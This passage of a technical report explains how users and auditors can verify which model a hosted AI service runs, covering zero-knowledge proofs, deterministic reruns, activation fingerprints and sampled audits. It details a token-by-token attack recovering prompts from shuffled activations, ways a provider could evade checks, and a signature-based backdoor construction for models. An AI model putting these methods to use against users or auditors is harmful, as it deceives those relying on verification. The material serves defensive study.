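MPC has better-developed protection against cheating. In a common design, the servers hold shares of each secret $x$ and of a tag $\alpha x$, and no single server knows $\alpha$. A server that changes its share of $x$ by $\delta$ would also have to change the tag by $\alpha\delta$, but without knowing $\alpha$ it can only guess that amount. The servers do the local arithmetic twice, once for values and once for tags, and the preparation takes more work. They can check all the tags together at the end, so the protection adds little traffic during the run.

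*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) lists Mosformer, a system of this general type for large transformers. It uses three servers and tolerates one that cheats. Such protocols ensure that the servers calculate correctly on the shares they received. They don't show that the owner supplied the advertised weights, so the user also needs the shares to be tied to a public commitment.

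### Recovering prompts from shuffled data

Some designers tried to avoid this overhead by scrambling a model's internal values instead of encrypting them. In *PermLLM* (2024) and *CENTAUR* (2024), one party randomly shuffles the values, and another applies softmax or a similar function to the shuffled list in plaintext. This is fast, and there are too many possible orders for anyone to guess the right one.

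An attacker doesn't have to guess the order, though, because shuffling leaves the values themselves unchanged. *PermLLM* acknowledges that someone could in principle run every possible prompt through the model and look for one that produces the same set of values. It considers this a danger only from attackers with exponential computing power, and it shows the shuffled values to the user rather than the provider.

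The search can be far shorter. In most language models, the values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who has a copy of the model and can tell which values belong to which token can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time. They try all 128,000 tokens in the first position, sort the resulting values, keep the token that matches best and move on to the second. A 100-token prompt takes about 13 million trials this way, while trying every combination would take more than $10^{510}$.

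In 2025 Thomas, Zahran and colleagues published attacks that recovered prompts from shuffled internal values, in *Hidden No More* (cited in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, 2026). *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports reconstructing more than 90% of prompts' content from unshuffled values in most of its settings, with early layers the most exposed. *CENTAUR*'s own tests showed a similar danger in unshuffled values, but some of its tests of shuffled values assumed an attacker who does not try to undo the shuffling.

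## Can an answer come with a mathematical proof that the right model produced it?

A provider can attach to a reply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. Anyone can check the proof against a public commitment to the weights, without seeing the weights. Until recently this worked only for small models. In November 2026 Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, released a research prototype called FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it proves about 110 tokens per second on a single GPU for a model with 400 billion weights. That takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing. The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while services normally run a floating-point version.

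The prover makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true, so the model's weights stay secret.

### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check it in 1977. To check whether $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random list of numbers $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Each step multiplies a matrix by a list, so for $n \times n$ matrices the check takes about $3n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$, or 50 million instead of 69 billion when $n = 4{,}096$.

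The test catches the forgery that got past the checksums against accidental faults by leaving every row and column total unchanged:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix},\quad C_{\text{forged}}=\begin{pmatrix} 27 & 14 \\ 35 & 58 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $r = (3, 10)$, then $Br = (75, 101)$ and $A(Br) = (277, 629)$, but $C_{\text{forged}}\,r = (221, 685)$, so the verifier rejects the product. This forgery passes only if the two numbers in $r$ are equal. The attacker knew that checking row totals is the same as using $r = (1,1)$ every time.

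If each number in $r$ is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong product passes at most half the time, and its chance of passing 20 independent tests is at most about one in a million. Picking the numbers from a larger range makes each test more reliable. A wrong product has at least one wrong entry, and once the verifier has picked the other numbers in $r$, at most one value of the number that multiplies this entry lets the product pass. If the verifier does all arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ (keeping only the remainder after division by $p$) and picks each number at random from all $p$ values, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$.

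Freivalds' test isn't enough for a hosted model, because the verifier needs the weights as well as the intermediate matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a commitment to secret weights doesn't let an auditor multiply them by $r$. The test also saves no computation when the model generates a single token, since that multiplies each matrix by just one list, so the verifier has to test many tokens together.

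### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a very long sum while the verifier calculates only one term. Take the polynomial

$$g(x,y) = 2xy + 3x + y$$

and suppose the prover claims that its values at the four points where $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1 add up to 10. (They are 0, 1, 3 and 6.) All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The prover adds up over $y$ only and sends the result, $s_1(x) = 8x + 1$. The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 1 + 9 = 10$.
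2. The verifier picks a random value for $x$, say 5, and computes $s_1(5) = 41$. The prover now has to show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 41$.
3. The prover sends $s_2(y) = g(5,y) = 11y + 15$. The verifier checks that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = 15 + 26 = 41$.
4. The verifier picks a random value for $y$, say 7, and computes $s_2(7) = 92$. It then works out $g(5,7)$ itself and also gets 92, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 12 instead. It would have to send a false first line, such as $8x + 2$, whose value at 5 is 42. To defend that value, it would have to send a false second line, such as $12y + 15$, whose value at 7 is 99. The verifier would find that $g(5,7)$ is 92, not 99, and reject the claim. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so in each round the prover avoids detection only if the verifier picks that point, which has a chance of one in 101.

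With $k$ variables, each raised to at most the power $d$, a false claim passes the check with probability at most $kd/p$. A sum of a billion terms needs only 30 variables, and so 30 rounds. In practice the random numbers come from a range far larger than 101 values. Sable, a recent system, uses about $2^{124}$ (Solberg (2026), in *Sable*).

To use sum-check on a matrix, engineers turn the matrix into a polynomial whose variables are the binary digits of the row and column numbers. For the matrix $A$ above, it is $a(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y$, which gives the four entries when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1. At other points it blends all the entries, so changing even one entry changes the polynomial almost everywhere. For the product $C = AB$, the polynomials satisfy

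$$c(x,y) = \sum_k a(x,k)\,b(k,y)$$

The verifier picks random $x$ and $y$, and the prover states the value of $c$ at that point. Sum-check then reduces checking that claim to checking one value of $a$ and one of $b$.

### From one layer to a whole model

The verifier still has to confirm those two values, one for a matrix of weights and one for the output of the previous layer. The prover can support a claim about the previous layer's output with another sum-check, which leads to claims about that layer's weights and input. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed this method of chaining layers, known as GKR. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that GKR suits neural networks because they already consist of layers.

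The chain of claims runs backwards from the reply to the prompt. The last claim is about the prompt, which the verifier knows, so the verifier can check that claim directly and never handles an intermediate matrix. It catches a faulty chip the same way it catches a forger, because a wrong intermediate value makes some claim in the chain false.

The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for the user and provider to exchange messages in every round. The prover computes each random number by hashing everything in the proof so far, so it can't know the number before it has fixed the message that the number tests. The result is a file that anyone can check later.

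Sum-check handles addition and multiplication, but softmax needs exponentials. For such functions, the designers fix a table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022, does this with fractions. Suppose the table has the entries 3, 5 and 7, each standing for an input–output pair, and the calculation used the first entry twice and the last once. The prover states these counts and shows that

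$$\frac{1}{z+3}+\frac{1}{z+3}+\frac{1}{z+7}=\frac{2}{z+3}+\frac{0}{z+5}+\frac{1}{z+7}$$

at a random $z$. If the calculation had used a 4, no counts would make the two sides agree except at a few values of $z$.

Modulo $p$, adding the same fraction $p$ times gives zero, so a prover could use a false entry $p$ times undetected. This is a concern for large models because a 16,384-token proof in Sable needs about 700 billion lookups, while the prime $p$ is only about 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of about a billion or fewer.

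Some operations are easier to check than to perform. To prove that a division is correct, the prover can supply the quotient and the remainder, as a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance* describes. For 17 divided by 5, the proof only has to show that $17 = 3 \times 5 + 2$ and that the remainder is smaller than 5.

### Tying the proof to secret weights

The chain leaves one claim to prove for each weight matrix, which is the value of its polynomial at a random point. The prover proves these claims with a polynomial commitment. In Sable, the prover first encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different sets of weights differ in at least about half their positions. It then publishes a single hash of the whole encoding. Later, it states the polynomial's value at the requested point and reveals a random sample of positions to show that the value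 is consistent with the published hash.

Each opened position reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and so recommends the present version only for openly published models. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches of requests, according to Solberg, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch. The provider then has to commit to the weights again, which takes about 39 minutes. FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes to produce could reveal something about the weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

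### Why the model has to use integers

These proofs use whole numbers modulo a prime, while models normally calculate with rounded floating-point numbers. Because of rounding, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and GPU software changes that order with the batch size. A tiny difference in the result can change one token, which can change the tokens after it. A proof requires a single correct answer for each input, so designers first rewrite the model in integers and specify exactly how each step rounds.

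They also have to keep every value below the prime. Otherwise a dishonest prover could replace a true value with one that differs from it by $p$, and every check would still pass. The sum of 32,768 products of eight-bit integers can reach about 540 million, which fits under Sable's prime with little room to spare.

The integer model behaves slightly differently from the original, as a quantised copy does. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The effect on useful work seems smaller. On two Qwen3 models, the integer version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Careless conversion does much more damage. In Lim and Yong's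 tests, an early version of TinyLlama wrote nonsense because it kept only 12 bits for the values passed between layers. Keeping about 24 bits fixed the problem.

The provider has to serve the integer model to users, or it will be unable to prove many honest answers. In a test of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched FlashProve's integer model at every position (Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). This is roughly what one would expect, since FlashProve's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. At that rate, if the differences were independent, only about one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout.

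*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that when a provider serves one model and proves another, each failed proof also reveals something about the model's hidden internal values, because those values affect whether the proof succeeds.

### What proofs cost

In January 2023, researchers were still measuring proof systems on small networks made only of simple layers (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, *The Cost of Intelligence*, 2023). In 2024, zkLLM extended proofs to language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-7B.

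Many later systems used GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved GPT-2's computation in under 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and proves whole replies at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2 over 512 tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the model FlashProve uses, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Infobae.

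| System | Model | Proving time per token | Time to check a proof | Proof size | Hardware for proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per pass | 2.4 s | 183 kB | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | under 25 s | – | – | CPU |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 6.5 s | – | – | 32 CPU threads |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.34 s | 1–3.7 s | – | – |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s | 1–3.7 s | – | – |
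| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.40 s | 0.42 s | – | – |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 51 s | – | – | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 s | 19 s | 141 MB | 1 RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.009 s | 17 s | 19 MB | 1 H100 |

The times per token are averages over a whole proof, so they depend on how many tokens the proof covers. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, a proof for 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long to produce as one for 4 tokens, because much of the work concerns the weights and is required even for a short text.

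The developers' own published speed-ups don't agree with each other. Wang and colleagues say zkAgent is 767 times as fast as zkGPT, which would put zkGPT at about 307 seconds per token, at least 12 times what Qu and colleagues reported. The longer text may explain some of the gap. Gailly and colleagues claim their system is 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art, although its time for GPT-2 is close to zkAgent's.

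Older estimates of how long it takes to prove a long reply also look too pessimistic. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need about 18 days for 2,000 tokens. That calculation assumes a separate proof for every token, but the prover can instead run the finished text through the model once, as in prefill, and prove that single pass. Wang and colleagues use this method.

GPT-2 Small is thousands of times smaller than the largest current models, so the results for it were weak evidence of whether the method would scale. The results for Sable and FlashProve are much better evidence. FlashProve's tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The prover only has to handle the weights in use, and it needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory. FlashProve's proofs cover at most 1,024 tokens, which is short for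 a real conversation, while Solberg measured Sable on texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens on top of the cost of inference. That is too much to pay for every chatbot message, but an auditor could afford to check a few thousand. A provider can also return its answers immediately and prove them later.

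The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks that one token was the most likely to follow the text before it. An optional setting checks the whole reply by a looser standard, apparently without slowing the prover. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable checks every token, the stopping rule and the sampling, using random numbers the provider doesn't choose.

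### Proving only part of the computation

A provider can reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of the work. Lim and Yong split a model into chunks, and the prover commits to the values passing between them before it learns which chunks it has to prove. On TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them.

Proving only a sample of the chunks gives a much weaker guarantee than proving all of them. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved 5 of 163 chunks in 21 minutes, on a machine with two terabytes of memory. Two of the five were fixed because they connect the proof to the prompt and the answer, and the other three were chosen at random from the remaining 161. A single false chunk among those 161 would therefore go undetected about 98% of the time, and an auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance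 of finding it.

Checking only a random sample also lets the prover cheat in a way that full proofs don't. If the sample depends only on a hash of the prover's commitments, the prover can try different false values until the sample misses them. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. To prevent this, the auditor has to supply a random number after the prover has committed.

Song's FlashProve-Next uses sampling and doesn't need an integer version of the model. The provider runs its normal floating-point software and records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. The proof shows that, for a random sample of blocks, the output is within rounding error of the correct result. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead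 of 315, and proofs then take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song is an independent researcher and reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on a model with 0.6 billion weights, so this approach is at an earlier stage than full proofs of integer models.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties a reply to a commitment, and the user still needs a reason to trust the model behind that commitment. Lim and Yong note that a commitment binds particular weights and not a marketing name. A provider could commit to a poor model from the start and correctly prove every bad answer it gives. Proofs are more useful when an outside evaluator has tested the model, because they can show that the provider is serving the same weights the evaluator tested. (Proving how a model was trained is a separate and harder task.)

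Neither testing nor a valid proof can rule out a backdoor, however. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes how a dishonest trainer could build one from a digital signature. The altered model gives whatever output the trainer wants when its input contains a valid signature, which the trainer can hide in small changes to the input. Without the trainer's secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input for which the altered model and the original give different outputs.

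Someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that withstands full inspection. These networks use random numbers as some of their weights, and the trainer draws them from a distribution slightly different from the expected one. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The second construction doesn't extend to today's language models, but the first defeats any evaluator who can only send a model questions.

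The proof system itself may have flaws. For correctness, the user has to trust the protocol and the verifier's software, but not the prover's, because a bug in the prover will normally just produce proofs that fail. A bug in the prover could also leak the weights, though, so secrecy does depend on the prover's software.

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify their protocol and to write a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier that users would normally run has not been verified this way, though it gave the same results as the slow one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Other designs have had less scrutiny. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes a method for adding zero-knowledge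 to proofs. The method rested on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer-reviewed, and its developers had an AI model formalise the main theorems in Lean as an additional check.

A sound proof system can also prove the wrong statement. Lim and Yong's checks on normalisation allow a range of values, and they haven't shown that every value in that range leads to the same reply. Their commitments depend on starting parameters generated from a secret, and anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs. They used test parameters, which are fine for measuring speed but unsafe for real use.

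Finally, a proof takes the model's input as given. If a model summarises a forged document, the provider can still prove that the right model produced the summary. The same applies to AI agents, which act on results from search engines and other tools. Wang and colleagues address part of this problem by adding proofs that the tool results are authentic, for instance that a web page came from a particular site over an encrypted connection. The proof would still pass if the site had published something false. For one session with a coding assistant, their whole proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

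## Can an answer be checked by running the model again?

Anyone who has a model's weights can check a reply by running the model again, but two honest runs often give slightly different numbers and sometimes different words. The checker can remove these differences by fixing the order of every calculation, or tolerate them and look for deviations too large to be rounding errors. Both approaches take far less computation than a cryptographic proof. A user who can't get the weights needs someone else to repeat the run.

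### Why honest runs differ

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, which is why most of the proof systems described earlier use integers. Between 2,048 and 4,096, for example, FP16 can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore has no effect, because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048, but adding 2 does:

$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 \qquad\quad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050$$

GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, where the same thing happens on a smaller scale.

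According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, answers don't differ between runs for the reason people often give, that the GPU's many cores may finish in a different order each time. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same bits every time, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same replies.

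The set of requests processed together varies between runs. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums alone. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts, which changes the order of addition. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. The type of GPU and the software version also affect the order. In a mixture-of-experts model, even the choice of weights for one token can depend on the other requests in the batch.

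Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the same question 1,000 times, with the software set to choose the most probable token every time. It got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 runs gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A checker who only compared the texts would therefore have accused an honest provider.

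### Making inference repeatable

The first remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. An ordinary kernel might split a KV cache of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when cores are idle, and into fewer pieces when they are busy. A batch-invariant kernel keeps the piece size fixed, for example at 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The order also has to be the same in prefill and decode, so that the checker can run the whole reply through the model in one pass and still expect identical bits.

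With these kernels, all 1,000 replies that Thinking Machines Lab generated were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with an eight-billion-weight model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26. Improving the attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds.

Within two weeks, the developers of the serving program SGLang had added the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that jobs in this deterministic mode took on average 34% longer with the two faster of SGLang's three attention kernels, and 45–55% longer with the third. SGLang also lets the user supply a seed, a number from which the software derives all its random choices, so that sampled replies are repeatable too. At the time, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, or models with each layer split across more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended the mode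 mainly for debugging.

Repeatability is also easy to lose. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested the first version of batch invariance in vLLM, another widely used serving program. All the small models they tried still gave results that depended on the batch, although they didn't test the model for which the developers had claimed success. But vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers made a training program and a serving program agree bit for bit, after examining every kernel call.

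Batch-invariant kernels don't make outputs match across different GPUs or software versions, so a checker needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. The provider also has to use these slower kernels for every request whose answer it may later have to defend.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

If the checker accepts small differences, the provider can leave its software nearly unchanged. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) have the provider send a short fingerprint with each reply. They noticed that rounding mostly disturbs the small numbers inside a model and barely changes the large ones, so for every 32 tokens the provider records the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer.

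To save space, the provider encodes both the values and their positions in a polynomial. Suppose there were only two values, 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7. Both points lie on the line $2x + 4$, so the provider can send just the coefficients 2 and 4. The checker reruns the model, finds the largest values at positions 3 and 7, and evaluates the line there to recover the provider's values. If the checker's largest values are at different positions, the polynomial gives meaningless numbers. The real fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the complete output of the last layer.

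The checker rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. Across several GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents. The smallest change Ong and colleagues tested, a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. They report no false alarms and no misses. They chose the thresholds after studying the errors in these same tests, so this result is weaker evidence than perfect accuracy on new tests would be, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

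Smaller changes are harder to catch. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was so narrow that Ong and colleagues think the method may need matching hardware to tell them apart. They also expect light fine-tuning and minor prompt edits to be much harder to detect. A hostile user might search for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check.

A more basic gap is that the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider can have a cheaper model write the reply, run the advertised model over the finished text once, and send a valid fingerprint. This would save much of the cost, because prefill has three to five times the throughput of decode, according to *DiFR*. That saving weakens the paper's argument that having to run the right model removes the incentive to cheat.

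SVIP, which Sun, Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, checks an answer without running the model again. The provider returns the model's internal values, and a small trained network checks whether they fit labels derived from the prompt. A secret that changes regularly makes the expected labels hard to forge. In Ong and colleagues' comparison, a check took 5.6 milliseconds, compared with 81 for TOPLOC. However, SVIP raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 4.41% of substitutions. A trusted party also has to train the network for each model, and a provider could obtain the secret by signing up as a customer.

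### Checking the words themselves

Fingerprints ignore how the software chose each token. Token-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR*, checks exactly that. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is the random number, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so an honest provider's choice can differ from the checker's only because of rounding.

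Suppose the checker's totals for three tokens are 5.30, 5.28 and 2.10, so it would choose the first. If the provider chose the second, the shortfall is 0.02, which rounding can explain. Choosing the third gives a shortfall of 3.20, which is too large to come from rounding. The checker averages these shortfalls over many tokens. In the tests, an honest provider's choices matched the checker's more than 98% of the time, so there was little noise that could hide cheating.

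Without a shared seed, the checker can only test whether the reply is about as probable as the model's replies usually are. This test needs five to ten times more text than with a shared seed to detect problems such as quantisation. A cheater can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average probability looks right, which doesn't work against Token-DiFR.

The second method, Activation-DiFR, produces a fingerprint, as TOPLOC does. The provider multiplies each vector of the model's internal values by a random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. The table gives results at settings that falsely flag at most 1% of honest samples, except for the TOPLOC and SVIP figures, which come from the comparison by Ong and colleagues.

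| Method | Sent with the reply | Detection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token | no errors on changed models, prompts or 16-bit for 32-bit precision | text that a cheaper model wrote |
| SVIP | 20 kilobytes per token | 4.41% of substitutions missed | a provider that learns the secret |
| Token-DiFR | nothing | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens; 8-bit KV cache within 1,000–5,000 | rare alterations; very small changes on mixed hardware |
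| Activation-DiFR | usually under 1 byte per token, up to 30 | 4-bit weights within 2–4 tokens; 8-bit KV cache within about 4–20 | text that a cheaper model wrote |

When honest providers use different GPUs, the checker has to tolerate more variation. Under these conditions, Token-DiFR's standard score failed to detect that one mixture-of-experts model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also failed to detect a bug that chose randomly between the two best tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large shortfalls helped detect both problems.

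One honest set-up of the same model deviated about as much as one with a deliberately compressed KV cache. The customer has to decide whether that is an acceptable variation or a breach of contract, because it isn't a statistical question. The tests also didn't cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to confirm.

### How many answers to check

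Nobody has to repeat every answer. If a provider alters a share $p$ of its answers and the checker examines $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a provider alters 1% of its answers and a customer checks 300 at random, the chance that at least one of the 300 was altered is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, if the provider alters a fraction $p$ of its answers, a 95% chance of checking at least one altered answer takes about $3/p$ checks, however many answers the provider gives in total.

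By the same arithmetic, if each check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 300 checks have a 95% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once. The false alarm rate per answer therefore has to be far below one in 300, or the checker has to judge many answers together. Token-DiFR judges them together in long samples, but a provider that swaps models on only 1% of requests dilutes the evidence a hundredfold.

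Random checks offer almost no protection against a single targeted alteration. If a provider changes one answer in a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require 950,000 checks. A user who depends on one particular answer should have that answer checked rather than rely on an audit of the whole service.

As with proofs of sampled chunks, the provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the checker will examine. This is called commit-and-sample.

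### Auditing a model that stays secret

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies commit-and-sample to models whose weights the customer cannot see. Its system, AFTUNE, covers both inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of a few layers each. As the model runs on ordinary GPUs, the provider stores the values passed between blocks and sends the customer hashes of them.

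Later the customer picks some blocks. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's side loads the weights for one block and checks the stored data against the hashes. It then repeats the calculation and reports whether the results agree. The weights never leave the provider, and the TEE needs memory for only one block.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so if the weights and the prompt match their commitments but the final output is wrong, at least one block must have been computed incorrectly. Replaying every block would find the error, and replaying a random sample might find it. A customer who checks ten of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of catching at least one incorrect block if 100 are incorrect, but a 1% chance if only one is.

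These odds favour the customer if a provider runs a cheaper model throughout to save money, because every block of the answer is then wrong and a single check is enough to catch it. But someone who wants to change the model's output can compute every block correctly except one. If a model has 32 layers in blocks of four, a customer who checks one of the eight blocks has a one-in-eight chance of catching the change.

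Recording this data slowed fine-tuning by 11–36% on two language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. The records took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples, and replaying one block took from 21 seconds to about two minutes. Larger blocks lowered the overhead but gave the customer fewer points at which to detect cheating.

Rounding errors can hide an attack when inference is checked by running the model again. In bfloat16, replaying a block gave errors about as large as the changes an attacker needs to make to the internal values to alter the model's output, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and Jin and colleagues treat 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking inference. But 32-bit weights take up twice as much memory as 16-bit ones, so decoding would run at roughly half the speed,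 and few providers would accept that. Jin and colleagues add that an attacker would rarely have time to work out the changes needed for an attack while a user waits.

AFTUNE also assumes that nobody can break the TEE. The party being checked owns the building that houses it, so that party could steal an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, and forge the result of every check. The scheme is more convincing if an independent company runs the TEE, but the weights would then have to leave their owner's machines.

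### Settling a dispute with one operation

If a provider and a challenger run the same model on the same prompt and get different results, a referee can find out who is wrong without running the model. In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described a practical scheme of this kind for ordinary programs.

Both parties commit to the state of the computation at the halfway point. If their commitments match, the error lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. They split that half in two and continue until they agree on the state before one operation and disagree on the state after it. The referee performs that operation. The 500-token reply from a 70-billion-weight model discussed earlier takes about $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or about $2^{46}$, so about 46 rounds are enough.

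The referee needs only a few numbers and a proof, provided by a tree of hashes, that they belong to the committed state. Such schemes therefore appeal to blockchain developers, for whom every calculation by the shared network is expensive. A survey by Allen and colleagues lists the approach as "optimistic execution delegation". It is optimistic because everyone accepts an answer unless somebody challenges it in time. This means at least one honest party has to repeat the work and object if the answer is wrong, and an answer isn't final until the deadline for objections has passed.

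If the two parties added the same numbers in different orders, rounding can make their hashes differ from the first sum onwards, and the search then leads the referee to a harmless difference. One solution is to fix the order of every operation in advance, on every type of chip, but this slows the computation.

The alternative is to compare actual values at a coarser level, such as one matrix multiplication, and let the referee accept any difference within a tolerance. The tolerance is hard to choose. For a sum of $n$ terms, the worst possible rounding error grows in proportion to $n$, but errors in both directions mostly cancel, so the typical error grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. For 4,096 terms, a tolerance wide enough never to reject an honest result is about 64 times the typical error. A cheater could add errors within that tolerance at every step, and AFTUNE's results in bfloat16 suggest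 that this can be enough to change an answer.

### What an outsider can detect

Most users have only an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. If the model's weights are public, they can run a trusted copy themselves and compare. Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, so they only have to confirm that the service chose the most probable token each time, or one almost as probable. This works today and catches honest mistakes such as a wrong prompt format. But a dishonest provider could serve the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other setting.

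*DiFR* summarises two methods that compare ordinary sampled replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect replies from the service and from a trusted source, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Their test needs no access to the model's internal scores. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues draw one reply from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then use the copy's probabilities to rank the service's reply among the others. That reply is equally likely to land at any rank if the service runs the same model, but the service's replies cluster at some ranks if it runs a different one. This second test couldn't reliably tell an 8-bit model from the original, whereas Token-DiFR could do so with a few thousand tokens.

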